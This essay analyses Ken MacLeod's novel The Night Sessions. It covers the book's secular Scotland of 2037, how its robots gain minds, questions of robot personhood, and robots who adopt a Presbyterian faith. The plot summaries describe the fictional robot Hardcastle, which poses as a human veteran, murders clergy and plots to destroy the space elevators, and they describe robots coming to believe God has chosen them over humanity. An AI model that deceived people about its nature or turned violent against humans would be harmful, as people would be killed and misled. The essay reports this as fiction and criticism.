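# Ken MacLeod's The Night Sessions (2008): robot personhood and religious terrorism

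## What happens in The Night Sessions, and where did the idea come from?

*The Night Sessions* (2008) is a science fiction police novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod. It takes place in 2037 in an independent and firmly secular Scotland, where a detective and his robot partner investigate a series of killings. The first victim is a Catholic priest, and the investigation leads them to a tiny Presbyterian sect and to robots who have adopted its faith.

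MacLeod lived on the Isle of Lewis until he was about ten, then spent the rest of his childhood in Greenock, an industrial town west of Glasgow. On Lewis, his father was a minister of the Free Presbyterian Church, a small and strict denomination. MacLeod told The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, that he became disillusioned with his early Trotskyism, joined the Communist Party in the mid-1980s and left around 1990, shortly before it dissolved. SF Encyclopedia's *MacLeod, Ken* describes him as an avowed socialist who is visibly sympathetic to libertarian thought.

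### The world of 2037

The novel's history departs from the real one after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The wars that follow in the Middle East fill the first two decades of the century and turn nuclear. Jerusalem is a radioactive ruin (Stoddard's 2009 review, *The Night Sessions*). The American-led coalition leaves only when it runs out of money and soldiers (Speculiction's *Review of The Night Sessions by Ken Macleod*, 2014). The coalition defeats militant Islam, and secular republics now govern the region. But the coalition's armies are gone and its economies are bankrupt, and the new republics prefer to do business with its competitors.

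People in Britain, the United States and their former allies call these wars the Faith Wars, while everyone else calls them the Oil Wars. John Richard Campbell, the New Zealander through whose eyes the reader first sees this world, thinks the coalition countries chose their name as a consolation, since a war against religious militancy is the only one they could pretend to have won. The choice of name is a sensitive subject. Campbell starts to say one name in front of the Scottish elders and corrects himself to the other, and a few minutes later he refrains from commenting when a maimed veteran says "Faith Wars".

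Religious factions at home had pushed for the war, and the soldiers who came back from it turned on them. Believers call this backlash the Great Rejection, and secularists call it the Second Enlightenment. The United States went through a civil war in which the rebels used a nuclear warhead, and Los Angeles is now a black plain with its streets still faintly visible from the air. An airline's recorded commentary calls the rebels "the Christian forces", which annoys Campbell, because just as many Christians were on the government's side. A Thirty-First Amendment to the Constitution, which MacLeod prints as the book's epigraph, denies that the American government has any foundation in Christianity or any other religion.

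The United Kingdom broke up into its constituent countries. A coalition of socialists, nationalists and Greens, remembered for queues and blackouts, governed Scotland before it became a republic. By the 2030s the country is busy again. The British had lived off oil, arms deals and finance under American protection. When that protection ended, they had to make things for themselves. The novel's Edinburgh has factory towers, high-rise farms and cars that run on compressed air. Two elevators carry freight into space, and a sunshade in orbit slows the warming of the planet.

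Scotland began its break with religion by force, using police units known as God squads to watch and brutalise congregations, with "boots on the floor of every church, chapel, synagogue and mosque". By 2037 the state has settled on a policy called non-cognisance, under which people may worship as they please but officials take no notice. They do not even acknowledge the title of a priest or bishop, according to *The Night Sessions* on the website Cloggie. The publisher, Orbit, describes a tolerant age without persecution in its outline beneath MacLeod's *An Extract from The Night Sessions*. But Campbell thinks Christians in Scotland live under an official disapproval that comes close to persecution.

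New Zealand adopted no such policy and became a refuge for American fundamentalists, who are unpopular there. A woman on Campbell's flight stopped going to church after some of them picketed her wooden church as heathen because its carvings looked Maori. The exiles also paid to turn Waimangu, one of the country's natural wonders, into a creationist park that presents the landscape as evidence for Noah's flood. Campbell works there as a robotics engineer, although he thinks it presumptuous to look for evidence of what the Bible already tells him. The park also shelters a second group of exiles, self-aware robots that look almost human and that people find disturbing.

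### The story

The prologue takes place one year before the main action. Campbell, a lay preacher in his twenties, preaches to the robots at Waimangu because they asked him to. A church in Scotland has somehow heard of his sermons. It has invited him by airmail to meet its elders and paid his fare. He must not phone or take a taxi. He walks from his airport hotel outside Edinburgh to a disused quarry, following a hand-drawn map.

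Six men in black hats and long black coats meet him there. They are the Kirk Session (the governing elders) of a Presbyterian congregation, the Free Congregation of West Lothian. Their leader, John Livingston, owns a small company that makes components for the space industry. The elders question Campbell closely on doctrine, and he passes. He then confesses that his listeners were machines, expecting this to end the matter, but Livingston already knows. He whistles, and a man named Graham Orr walks out from behind a rock. Campbell takes him for a robot, but Orr is a veteran with artificial limbs and an artificial face, and he carries the brain chip of his wartime robot partner in his skull. The Waimangu robots had been passing the sermons on to other robots, including Orr's partner. Orr heard them through his partner and took them to Livingston.

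The elders accept Campbell as a brother, tell him not to contact them, and leave the quarry in different directions. He spends the rest of his week seeing what a godless city looks like. One night he finds the courage to enter a dance club in a former church, where he ends up dancing with a man in a frilly dress. The bouncer is Orr, who gives no sign of knowing him.

Livingston tells Campbell that every other church has compromised and that his own people are "the remnant" of the true covenanted Church of Scotland. The claim has its roots in the seventeenth century. In 1638 thousands of Scots signed the National Covenant, pledging to resist the changes Charles I was forcing on their church. A second pact, the Solemn League and Covenant, followed in 1643. The Covenanters, who held to these pledges, governed Scotland for a time. After the monarchy was restored in 1660, the crown brought back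 bishops and persecuted the Presbyterians who would not accept them. In May 1679 nine Covenanters ambushed the coach of James Sharp, the Archbishop of St Andrews, on a moor in Fife and killed him. Presbyterians remember the government's repression in the years that followed, with about a hundred executions, as the Killing Time. It ended with the revolution of 1688, and a settlement in 1690 made the national church permanently Presbyterian. Deighton (2010), in *The Night Sessions by Ken MacLeod*, labels the novel's sect "of the Third Covenant", which would make its covenant the successor to those of 1638 and 1643.

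The main story begins when a bomb kills a Catholic priest in his Edinburgh flat. Detective Inspector Adam Ferguson takes the case with Skulk, his leki, a self-aware police robot with a small three-legged body. Non-cognisance hampers the investigation at once. As Allie (2012) points out in *The Night Sessions by Ken MacLeod*, Ferguson does not officially know that the dead man was a priest. Political terrorism has become so rare that one character is surprised the police still have a bomb squad.

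Ferguson is a veteran of the God squads. At the Edinburgh book festival, Nic Clarke of Strange Horizons heard MacLeod call Ferguson the "anti-Rebus", a reference to the hard-drinking detective in Ian Rankin's crime novels. Ferguson is happily married, drinks moderately and goes by the book. He is also ashamed of what he did in the squads. He remembers the first time he hit a suspect, the blood on the metal and the welt on the man's cheek, and discovering that other people's pain did not hurt him. His wife says "Try not to attack anyone" when he tells her that the inquiry requires him to go to church on Sunday.

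The second victim is the Episcopalian Bishop of St Andrews, whose killing, as Deighton remarks, echoes the murder of Archbishop Sharp in 1679. The detectives are unlikely to see the parallel, because Scottish schools no longer teach the country's religious conflicts. Clarke blames much of the disaster on this ignorance, because neither Ferguson's team nor his superiors believe that faith could drive anyone so far until it is too late. The character who does know the history is Grace Mazvabo, a Christian academic, who thinks Scotland has lost "a way of making sense of itself" by rejecting its churches.

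Suspicion falls first on militant atheists who might find the state too soft on religion, but shifts when the killers start choosing godless targets as well. One of Ferguson's colleagues, Mikhail Aliyev, pursues his part of the inquiry through the city's nightclubs. In New Zealand, Campbell begins to have doubts about some of what is going on around him, and Cloggie confirms that they are justified. The two storylines meet in Campbell's sermons, which his listeners call the Night Sessions because the time difference means it is the middle of the night on one side of the world. Boomtron's *The Night Sessions by Ken MacLeod Review* finds two further meanings in the title, the dance nights in Edinburgh and a series of secret meetings between Skulk and the lieutenant it served under in the army. The title presumably also refers to the Kirk Session.

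The solution lies with the robots, which guard buildings, staff museums and provide technical support. People have stopped noticing them, so they can take part in a conspiracy unobserved. Campbell's preaching has reached some of them. Others may have inherited the religious wrath of soldiers who died beside them in battle, which is how io9's *Do Protestant Terrorist Robots Have Souls?* sums up the answer to the mystery. Besides killing a few clergymen, the conspirators are planning what Orbit's outline calls "disaster on a biblical scale".

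The book's villain is Hardcastle, a renegade robot on the terrorists' side that has already killed and, at the climax, is ready to destroy itself to kill again. Skulk2, an offshoot of Skulk, goes after Hardcastle for the police on a mission it does not expect to survive. Clarke calls the conclusion "strikingly brutal".

Speculiction describes a scene near the end in which one group of robots goes on mechanically following orthodoxy while others stand apart and watch. Boomtron reports that Campbell's religious views change radically and rather suddenly. The Ohuiginn blog, in *Book*, describes what seems to be the same change, with a true believer undone when he has to face the contradictions of the Bible. Cloggie adds that a third story runs beneath Ferguson's and Campbell's, and that MacLeod reveals it only at the end. It concerns what happens when robots find religion, and it gives the evangelist's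 question "are you saved" a more practical meaning than usual.

### Where the idea came from

In *Turbulent Years Ahead*, an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books, MacLeod told Winter (2014) that the book came out of the "New Atheist moment", the few years in the mid-2000s when several polemics against religion became bestsellers. He read Sam Harris's *The End of Faith* in 2006, on the plane home from a science fiction convention in Boston. In 2007 he read the books by Richard Dawkins, Christopher Hitchens and Daniel Dennett, and a less famous one by the French philosopher Michel Onfray.

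MacLeod already had in mind a more drastic programme, proposed by the Iranian revolutionary Mansoor Hekmat. Hekmat wanted the law to make religions register as private foundations or profit-making companies. They would pay taxes, submit to inspection and obey the laws on labour, children's rights, sex discrimination, libel, incitement and the treatment of animals. The state would treat the "religion industry" much as it treats the tobacco industry. MacLeod called this "deeply illiberal and not something I would endorse for a moment", but he drew on it when he imagined the Second Enlightenment. He also used a gentler idea of Dennett's, that even without a law, a politician who professed a religion would raise doubts about his or her judgment and good manners.

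Neither scheme appears in the novel unchanged. Hekmat's inspectors somewhat resemble the God squads, though without the beatings, and the embarrassment that surrounds religion in 2037 is close to what Dennett had in mind. Non-cognisance conflicts with Hekmat's scheme, since a state that officially ignores churches can hardly register and inspect them. Cloggie thought the setting matched the hardline secularism of MacLeod's blog. That may be fair to the blog, but the interview points the other way on the use of force. Stoddard found the path to this secular society disturbingly authoritarian but did not think MacLeod was recommending it.

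The novel's central premise is that if the real wars of the 2000s ended in defeat and disaster, people would blame religion on all sides, and a secularisation that might otherwise take generations would come in one violent surge. MacLeod himself thinks economic and strategic interests explain those wars well enough. He had seen gradual secularisation for himself. A few days before he spoke to Winter, he had looked for the church in Greenock where his father used to preach and found a second-hand furniture store there.

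By his own account, though, MacLeod invented all of this to support "a really cool idea: Presbyterian terrorists!" He needed a country that might drive dull, law-abiding churchgoers to violence, or one where people might at least think it had. That qualification matters for the plot because, although the God squads gave Scottish believers a real grievance, by 2037 the squads are gone and the state leaves worshippers alone. Livingston's sect is therefore hiding from a government that is trying to ignore it.

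MacLeod pitches each of his later novels to himself as a science fiction version of some other genre, and for this one he chose the Scottish crime novel. He knew the Presbyterians from home. He argued with his parents about evolution, and told The Herald that he "got young Earth creationism before it was cool". He also described the church of his childhood as dogmatic, narrow, afraid of dangerous ideas, and intensely concerned that people should get their ideas right. In the novel, the elders in the quarry take Campbell through the catechism to check that he has his ideas right.

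## How do the robots get minds, and are they treated as persons?

In the novel, self-awareness emerged by accident during the Faith Wars among combat mechs, armed robots that fought alongside human soldiers. Campbell sounds a little wary of this story when he tells it to the elders in the quarry, saying that minds "emerged, we're told," in the fighting. io9 says only that it happened "somehow".

MacLeod explains how the robots became self-aware in a single sentence, which the French scholar Hélène Machinal quoted in *Réflexions sur le posthumain* (2014). Robots read human faces and feelings much better than people do, and they became self-aware through "relentless battlefield selection for more predictive, and thus more accurate, theories of mind". A theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or feels. Presumably, machines that could guess what a gunman would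 do next outlasted those that could not, and a machine good enough at modelling other minds ended up with a model of its own mind. A later remark about Skulk fits this order. Engineers at Honeywell gave it the capacity to emulate emotions, including boredom, which they added "in an idle moment". Only afterwards did it develop "a self-model" and begin to feel those emotions.

In this sentence, MacLeod doesn't explain whether the armies copied the software of the machines that survived or the machines rewrote themselves. He also doesn't explain why having a model of oneself should make boredom feel like anything. Still, his account, which attributes self-awareness to prediction, is more definite than the version in Boomtron, which attributes it to the horrors of war.

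### Trolleys, tripods and a Sony flop

Most robots in 2037 have no minds. On Campbell's flight, coffee is served by a machine with an oval head, a smile-shaped speaker grille and a roughly feminine torso on a cone like a long skirt. When he thanks it, it tells him he is welcome. The woman beside him says he needn't bother, because these things are "no smarter than ATMs". "I thank ATMs," he replies. She is probably right about the coffee machine, but a robot's looks are a poor guide to whether it has a mind, since the police robot with three legs does have one.

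In the novel, a self-aware mind in a robot body is called a KI, for kinetic intelligence, and a law-enforcement KI is a leki. Lekis have passed the Turing test, meaning a questioner cannot tell their answers from a person's. Every detective works with one. Ferguson's leki, Skulk, looks like a scale model of a Martian fighting machine from *The War of the Worlds*. It is about two metres tall but light enough to cling to his back while he cycles. Lekis examine crime scenes and detect lies during interrogations, so the police still use the talent for reading people that robots developed in the wars.

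The humanoid robots came later, after machines had become conscious and investors wanted some that looked like people. Sony built about a thousand, according to M. A. Orthofer's 2013 review of MacLeod for the Complete Review. They failed because they fell into what roboticists call the uncanny valley, looking human enough to disturb people but not enough to pass as human. The humanoids could see this unease on people's faces, and most came to share it. In the passage that Machinal quotes, most moved into "more functional bodies". The rest could not, because their shape was part of who they felt they were. About two hundred of them took jobs in orbit, and roughly a hundred more settled at Waimangu.

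Boomtron quotes a humanoid in the refuge who works as an exhibit for the park. The creationists have just reclassified its kind from "fully human post-Diluvial local variety" to "extinct large-brained ape", after somebody at the Institute reviewed the literature and decided that the fossils did not justify an upright stance. Now it has to shamble about grunting, and its back hurts. This is presumably the robot that Machinal calls Piltdown, after the forged fossil that passed for decades as a missing link between apes and humans. She reads the name as a joke about the theory of evolution, which the park rejects. The refuge is itself ironic, since the robots it shelters owe their minds to a process of selection.

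Machinal also counts the *mutilados*, maimed veterans with prostheses, among the figures that blur the distinction between people and machines. The same technology produced the prostheses and the humanoids' bodies, so the robot Hardcastle can pass for a wounded man.

### Skulk and its copy

Skulk, short for Skullcrusher, had a combat mech's body during the wars and an army lieutenant as its human partner. Afterwards people became afraid of armed machines that could think for themselves, and Skulk's body was replaced with a leki's. Clarke, in Strange Horizons, quotes the words "traumatic experience" for the change and "degraded" for the new form. Skulk has never got over it. Ferguson's response is "Tough shit", because he thinks nobody could trust a robot with weapons like that. That is a good reason to disarm Skulk, but it hardly settles why Skulk had to give up the rest of its body or why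 its distress should count for so little.

Ferguson shows more understanding about Skulk's friendships. When he discovers that Skulk has been secretly meeting its old lieutenant, Skulk attributes the meetings to "the man-machine bond". Ferguson swears, then concedes that a bond formed in combat can be stronger than one formed in "kicking down a few doors together". Skulk made that friendship in a different body, and it survived the transfer along with Skulk's memories and sense of loss. Everyone, including Skulk, treats the leki and the combat mech as the same individual.

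Late in the book, Ferguson needs someone to go after Hardcastle. In the conversation leading up to his request, Skulk is asked whether it is saved and whether it is willing to die. It says it is saved, since a machine is saved when it has a back-up. Its willingness to die depends on the circumstances. With a recent back-up, it would lose "only a chassis and some hours of experience". It has a strong self-preservation routine, but with enough motivation it could override the routine and "toggle to self-sacrifice mode". It adds that it is somewhat uneasy about where the conversation is going.

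Skulk agrees to make the back-up. The copy finds itself, with "no experience of transition", in an unfamiliar machine body that has "the wrong number of limbs, and of senses". It no longer feels the constant presence of other conscious minds. About two milliseconds later it realises that it is separate from the Skulk that put it in this position, and it is furious. Its new senses and sense of self come together out of that fury, and it becomes Skulk2.

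Losing a chassis and some hours of experience matters little to Skulk, who will still be around whatever happens, but they are the whole of Skulk2's separate life. Machinal concludes that identity in the novel depends on one particular pairing of a mind with a body, so that a mind moved into another body becomes a different subject. That fits Skulk2 but not Skulk, who changed bodies after the war and remained Skulk, however unhappily. The important difference seems to be that the original is still running when Skulk2 wakes up. A mind in this world can apparently survive a move to another body, but once there are two of it, each has its own life to lose.

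Skulk2 then makes the switch, in a passage that Clarke quotes, and stops worrying about its own fate. It directs its empathy to Hardcastle's past and possible future victims, and its only remaining self-interest is to rid itself of shame at the team's failure to prevent the robot's crimes. A surprising amount of Skulk is left. Pity and shame might drive a brave human officer to do the same, but the officer would have to master his fear, while Skulk2 can turn its fear off.

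Skulk2 chooses its sacrifice, but much as a conscript chooses to be brave, in a situation that others have arranged. It switches off its self-preservation routine itself, and by Skulk's account only a strong motive can override that routine, so its reasons have to come before the switch. But Skulk, not Skulk2, agreed to the copy, at the request of the detective it works for. By the time Skulk2 can have an opinion, it is already in the wrong body with a mission to carry out. After the switch, it no longer feels the fear that might have made it reconsider.

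Machinal interprets the switch as a return to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the built-in rules that require a robot to put human safety and human orders before its own survival. The comparison fits the outcome better than the process, since Asimov's robots need no special motive to obey. Speculiction also connects what the police ask of Skulk to Asimov, and compares Skulk to R. Daneel Olivaw, the robot detective of *The Caves of Steel*.

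Clarke thinks MacLeod is using Skulk2 to explore the mind of a robotic suicide bomber, which obeys commands without wavering and knows that death is not the end because, even without a heaven, there is a back-up. Skulk2 does obey, but the back-up probably doesn't comfort it. It knows that Skulk has survived, and its first reaction is rage.

### Servants and old soldiers

The humanoids have no human rights, according to Orthofer's review. Allie thinks people accept robots only when the robots are inferior and subservient. The narrator calls Skulk "it", but several reviewers, including Allie, use "he".

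Other people decided where to put Skulk's mind. The humanoids seem to have decided for themselves, though people everywhere recoiled from their faces, and at Waimangu the creationists still decide whether a robot is a man or an ape. The robots are quite free in some ways. They emigrate, take work in orbit and ask a preacher to preach to them, and Skulk keeps its private appointments. But they seem to have no protection when people would prefer a robot to be smaller, unarmed or bent double.

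Clarke finds the novel's themes most interesting in its treatment of robots "as underclass" and "as returned soldiers unwanted by society". The comparison with soldiers holds up well. In MacLeod's prologue, the coalition's human veterans draw generous benefits from the Oil for Blood Programme, and the worst injured can get artificial bodies that work almost perfectly. Skulk fought in the same wars but had a working body taken away. io9 compares the KIs' trauma to that of human veterans and adds that the people the KIs fought to protect have rejected them.

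By the end, some of the robots "want space to themselves," meaning both room to live and outer space. Machinal, who quotes the line, sees this demand as a sign that robots have started to think of themselves as a group with political claims.

### How much does the novel make of all this?

In her larger argument about genre, Machinal says that detective stories are always about identity, because somebody has to find out who the culprit is. They flourished in the late nineteenth century, when the theory of evolution had replaced Adam with an ape-like ancestor and people were uneasy about where they came from. Now people are uneasy about a future in which they may be impossible to tell from machines, so MacLeod's detective story has to be science fiction as well. She defines "humanity" as the capacity to become a subject, an individual, and by that definition Skulk is something like a human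 robot. Her posthuman is therefore mainly a machine that has evolved towards us, rather than the more familiar person who has left ordinary humanity behind.

She is less convincing when she brings in Descartes, for whom a human being was a mechanical body joined to a thinking substance. She suggests that the robots became conscious through a union of this kind, and so moved towards humanity. But in the passage she quotes, the robots develop selves by getting better and better at prediction, with nothing added from outside. Campbell recognises this as a materialist account. He tells the elders that artificial intelligence is among the secularists' proudest boasts, because they claim to have made a rational soul without God.

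Several reviewers wanted more about the robots. The Ohuiginn blog's *Book* complains that theories of robotic personhood come second to the thriller. Speculiction found the categories of robot poorly defined and thought MacLeod had no interest in settling where robots stand in relation to people. Allie wished for some sense of how the robots view their makers, and told a reader who loves sentient machines that she would not recommend the book for those alone. But Publishers Weekly praised the novel's exploration of robot consciousness and of what robots mean to society.

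The complaint is mostly fair, since a novel that explains the origin of machine minds in one sentence won't satisfy readers who came for the theory. The categories are clearer than Speculiction suggests, but the law is vague, and none of these reviewers says who owns a leki or whether destroying one would be a crime. In one place, though, the thriller plot helps. Skulk2 exists because someone has to stop the villain, and its few milliseconds of confusion raise the problems of copying and consent more sharply than a debate between the characters would have.

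### The Corporation Wars and later remarks

MacLeod returned to accidental minds in *The Corporation Wars*, a trilogy published in 2016 and 2017. It is set a thousand years from now, when robots are preparing a distant solar system for human settlers (Letson, 2018, *Russell Letson Reviews The Corporation Wars*). The artificial intelligences in charge, known as the Direction, do not allow robots to become self-aware. When some do, the Direction fights them with an army of long-dead war criminals, whose stored personalities have been put into robot bodies.

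Hibbert, in *The Corporation Wars*, describes robots that become self-aware in steps. Two mining robots working for different companies run into each other and find that their interests conflict. Each then realises that it has interests, and from there becomes aware of itself. The publisher's outline, on the same page as Orbit Books' *Meet the Author*, gives the cause as a fluke of nature, "a contractual overlap, and a loop in its subroutines". Much as in *The Night Sessions*, a machine becomes self-aware by having to reckon with somebody else, though here in a commercial dispute instead of on the battlefield. The miners can also pass the discovery on to any nearby robot with enough computing power.

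The trilogy spells out the law that the earlier novel left vague. The rebels, called freebots, are property, but corporations are legal persons, so each freebot registers a corporation that owns its body, acts and thoughts. This works because the accounts list the freebots as "malfunctioning and of low value", which lets them buy themselves as scrap through shell companies. "We would prefer to be recognized as persons in our own right," one says in a passage Letson quotes, but this is the best they can do for now.

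Another review, the Libertarian Futurist Society's *The Corporation Wars*, doubts that a ban on machine self-awareness is a plausible policy. Hibbert worries instead that the characters are too ready to believe, on an authority's word, that certain others have no inner life, and he points out that people have often believed this of their enemies. Campbell's neighbour on the plane makes a similar judgment about the trolley, with less at stake.

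In *AI and SF*, an essay from around the time of the first volume, MacLeod called himself "deeply sceptical" about self-aware AI in the near future. An American law firm had just licensed ROSS, a legal research system based on IBM's Watson. The only fictional AI it reminded him of was the City Fathers in James Blish's *Cities in Flight*, a bank of computers that helps a mayor run New York for millennia and never rebels. He thought Blish had come closer to real AI than almost all later science fiction. The danger he took seriously was what people might do with such tools, such as automating a drone strike from the choice of target to the killing. He called stories about rebel robots myths that let people explore their own alienation. Robots are interesting in fiction because they have the human abilities to work, speak, co-operate and resist. This fits well with Clarke's reading of the robots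 as workers and discarded soldiers.

MacLeod told The Herald in 2016 that an artificial intelligence's motives must be either hardwired or self-generated, and that self-generated ones might have nothing to do with anything we would find attractive or interesting. The robots of *The Night Sessions*, which got their minds by learning to predict ours, are far more like us. They feel boredom and shame, and they have trouble with their bodies.

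MacLeod used to think he had a consistent answer to the "hard problem" of consciousness, the problem of explaining why there is any subjective awareness at all. He told Orbit Books that long online arguments in the 1990s and some further reading convinced him he was mistaken. The trilogy contains a consistent answer, but he said he could not necessarily defend it rigorously. That may be why *The Night Sessions* moves so quickly past the point where Skulk stops emulating boredom and starts to feel it.

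MacLeod is still sceptical about current systems. The outline of an interview from early 2026, Plutopia News Network's *Ken MacLeod* (2026), lists this scepticism among the topics, putting "AI" in quotation marks and using the adjective "power-hungry". In the essay, he had been more open about the long run. He doubted that self-aware software would arrive this century but thought it almost certain within the millennium, adding that "it could even happen by mistake".

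## Why do some robots take up religion, and how does it lead to terrorism?

The robots at Waimangu begin by asking Campbell about his faith. He guesses that life in a creationist park has made them curious about the basis for creation science. He answers, they ask for more, and soon they are gathering in the woods to hear him preach. He thinks of them as a small circle and does not know that anyone else is listening.

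Cloggie explains that Campbell's listeners broadcast his sermons to interested robots around the world. By Graham Orr's account, the sermons reach Livingston through the robot partner in Orr's skull. Livingston plays recordings to his elders, who have no ordained minister, and they are delighted. He praises the sermons as "experimental", an old Presbyterian word for preaching that draws on religious experience. Once the elders have questioned Campbell, they plan to show his sermons to the whole congregation on a television screen, relayed from the eyes of the robots in Waimangu. These relays are the Night Sessions of the title, a pun that Deighton enjoys.

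The sect is oddly trusting in getting its preaching through a network that belongs to the robots, given how wary Livingston is of surveillance. He meets Campbell in a quarry because "walls have windows", and forbids Campbell to store the map on any electronic device.

### The argument in the quarry

When Campbell confesses that he has been preaching to robots, Livingston asks how he can justify it. "Because they asked me to," Campbell says, and he can't think of a better answer. Livingston reminds him that the Gospels warn against casting pearls before swine and giving holy things to dogs. Campbell's answer is good enough to meet this objection, because his robots keep coming back to hear more instead of trampling what they are given, as the swine do.

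The robots ask to hear the gospel, but Campbell doesn't know whether it can do them any good. Christianity offers to save souls, and he tells the elders that he makes "no claims" about whether robots have them. He disowns the "rash and forward theological speculations" he published in his teens. Clarke and Cloggie both report that he believes robots might have souls, but in the quarry he will say only that they have "rational minds".

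Campbell's bigger argument is aimed at the secularists, who boast of having made a rational soul without God. He asks whether this triumph would "turn to ashes in their mouths" if the robots themselves acknowledged their true Creator.

A robot that believed in God would be embarrassing for secularists, but it wouldn't refute materialism. Materialists think that matter arranged in the right way can reason. They have never thought that the many reasoning humans who believe in God proved them wrong, so a believing robot needn't trouble them either. Campbell also needs the robots to be rational, since their acknowledging God would otherwise carry no weight, and so he has to grant most of what the secularists boast about. A believing robot would be more of a threat to another secularist idea, that clear thinking leads people away from religion, but only if it had found God by itself, and these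 robots had a preacher.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with what Campbell says on the plane. He tells his neighbour that fossils are only "boneshaped stones" and that astronomers measure beams of light, from which they have no right to infer that distant suns exist. By that standard, he could hardly infer a rational mind from a robot's earnest questions, let alone use the robot's faith as evidence against materialism.

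Livingston then restates the argument for him. In the Book of Numbers, the prophet Balaam beats his donkey for refusing to carry him further, and God gives the animal the power of speech. Livingston suggests that if God could speak through a donkey, He could speak through a robot, whether or not it had a soul. Campbell is greatly relieved and agrees that this is exactly what he means.

Livingston's comparison with Balaam's ass differs somewhat from what Campbell meant, because Campbell's argument depends on the robots having minds of their own, and God could speak through the ass even if it had no mind. The comparison removes the problem about souls, but it provides no way to tell whether a robot is speaking for God or for itself. In the Bible story, the ass also sees an angel that the prophet riding it does not, so a church that takes the comparison seriously could end up taking instructions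 from its robots. It could also use them for God's work without ever deciding what it owes them, which is more or less how everyone else in 2037 treats robots.

Anthony Boucher's short story "The Quest for Saint Aquin" (1951) comes much closer to what Campbell hopes for. In Boucher's future, a government called the Technarchy has banned religion, and the Catholic Church survives in secret. The pope sends a priest named Thomas to find the body of Aquin, an evangelist who converted everyone who heard him and whose corpse has reputedly never decayed. Thomas travels on a talking robot donkey, a "robass", which knows theology well and keeps tempting him to cut corners. When he finds the body, he discovers that Aquin was a robot with a perfectly logical mind who had concluded by reasoning that God exists.

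That really would embarrass a secularist, because Aquin didn't get his faith from anyone else. He preached to human beings, whereas in *The Night Sessions* a human being preaches to robots. But Boucher complicates the Church's victory. The robass wants Thomas to report that he has found the saint's uncorrupted body, which would be true in a way and would win converts. At the end of the story, Thomas is still unwilling to deceive anyone. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem noticed that Aquin had himself been deceiving people by passing as a man, and that he "died" because he wouldn't reveal himself by going to a mechanic.

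### Orr and Hardcastle

Graham Orr is also a robot. According to Realini Ionescu's 2025 Goodreads review, the real Orr died in the Faith Wars and the robot Hardcastle took his identity. Another Goodreads reviewer, Felix Zilich, writes that the police are hunting for either a robot posing as a human or a human posing as a robot.

This changes the meaning of the quarry scene. When Campbell is unsure what he is looking at, the stranger falsely tells him "I'm not a robot". He adds that people often mistake him for one, that he sometimes relies on this, and that "it's not entirely a mistake". Then he parts his hair to show the scar where he says his partner's chip went in.

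Campbell helps the lie along by thinking of an excuse for the robot, Orr. By this time doctors can regrow almost any tissue, so nobody needs an artificial face, and Campbell wonders why Orr has kept his. He is too flustered to ask, but he finds an answer in his own religion. Regrowing tissue requires embryonic stem cells, and strict Christians regard using them as murder.

The sermons must have taken a shorter route than Campbell is told. If Orr isn't alive, no partner was whispering to him, and Hardcastle presumably heard the sermons from other robots and itself brought them to Livingston. The prologue doesn't make clear whether Livingston knows what he is dealing with.

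Healey, in *Night Sessions by Ken MacLeod*, thought the culprit became clear quite early but the full list of reasons came only at the end. Livingston accuses other churches of compromising with the secular state, "the Papists", modernists and several kinds of Protestant. His complaint makes sense of the first two victims, a Catholic priest and an Episcopalian bishop.

The later targets are in space. According to Ionescu, the conspirators blow up the soletas, the huge orbiting disks that shade the Earth, so that people will feel the wrath of God. Ferguson says the soletas can be replaced. But the conspirators also target the two space elevators, and without those, replacing the soletas might take years, if it were possible at all. Hardcastle goes to destroy the Atlantic elevator with the help of other robots it has won over.

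Livingston hints at this in the prologue, when the shadow of a soleta passes over the elders. He makes his money from the space industry, but he thinks blocking the sun is a little presumptuous, and he quotes the psalm in which the heavens belong to the Lord and the Earth to the children of men. Campbell points out that the soletas are meant to correct earlier meddling with the Earth. Livingston concedes the point but doesn't seem much moved.

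According to Ionescu, the robots believe that humans have had their chance and that God, disgusted with them, has chosen the robots instead. Hardcastle also wants revenge. Boucher's robass mentions a robot on a space station that worshipped a god of robots and refused to believe that men had made it, an allusion to Isaac Asimov's story "Reason" (1941). Hardcastle's faith is closer to that robot's than to Aquin's. That faith would also explain why some of the robots want space to themselves. Cutting the space elevators would keep most people on the ground, and many of the humanoid robots already live in orbit.

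The alliance is strange because a religion in which God has given up on humanity has no place for Livingston and his elders. Graeme's Fantasy Book Review (2008) asks how far Hardcastle was its own person, and how far it was influencing the sect or being influenced by it. Hardcastle seems to have done much of its own thinking, but its reasoning follows Livingston's. He has already concluded that God has rejected every church except one small remnant, and the robots only have to extend that rejection from the churches to humanity.

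### Why these robots?

io9's suggestion that robots inherited the religious wrath of soldiers who died beside them fits Hardcastle well. On this view, a robot catches faith by identifying with a human comrade. If Hardcastle was Orr's partner in the war, as its cover story implies, then it lost him and took over his name and his face. This may have been grief, although it was also a good disguise.

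In MacLeod's novel, robots became self-aware by getting better at predicting people, and a good model of a devout soldier has to include his beliefs. This suggests how a robot might inherit a soldier's religion. The robot would still have to go from modelling a belief to holding it, but Skulk made a similar change when it stopped emulating boredom and began to feel it. This doesn't explain the robots at Waimangu, which Sony built to sell and which came to religion by asking an engineer about it.

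Rejection explains more of the robots' conversions. The combat robots lost the trust of the people they had fought for, and the humanoids were unwanted from the start. Clarke describes "the desperate overlooked searching for some other purpose in life". Gökçe, a Turkish reviewer on Goodreads, thinks that if robots are artificial slaves, it is no surprise that they look for liberation in religion. A preacher who takes the robots' questions seriously would be hard to resist, especially when the park's owners can't decide whether the robots are men or apes. But Skulk, which also fought in the war and resents losing its body, works for the police. Bad treatment may make a robot want something to believe in without making it a killer.

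Clarke's idea of the obedient robot bomber, with a back-up in place of heaven, better explains why a robot might be willing to die than why it would want to kill. Skulk2 is just as ready to die, and its mission is to stop Hardcastle. Hardcastle also doesn't seem especially obedient, since it recruits other robots to a cause that its human allies could hardly share. Graeme's review found the last confrontation almost "throwaway", because more robots, good or bad, could so easily be made, and the two robots mostly argue about logic.

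Clarke argues that the state's repression of religion gave fundamentalists, who already thought of this world as a poor substitute for the next, "more to kick against, and less to lose". Ferguson can't see this connection. He tells his wife it gives him the creeps that something like this can still happen after "all we did back then". Clarke finds his failure to see it hard to believe in a man who lived through years of religious violence, unless guilt has put him in denial, and she sees no other sign of that in the book. His team's ignorance of Scotland's religious wars makes matters worse.

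Repression is a good explanation for Livingston, who remembers the God squads and holds a grievance, but a poor one for Campbell, who grew up in a country where Christians could worship as they liked, or for the robots, whom nobody persecuted for their religion. But it did drive Livingston's church so far underground that it welcomed a preacher, and a friend, whom it had met through machines.

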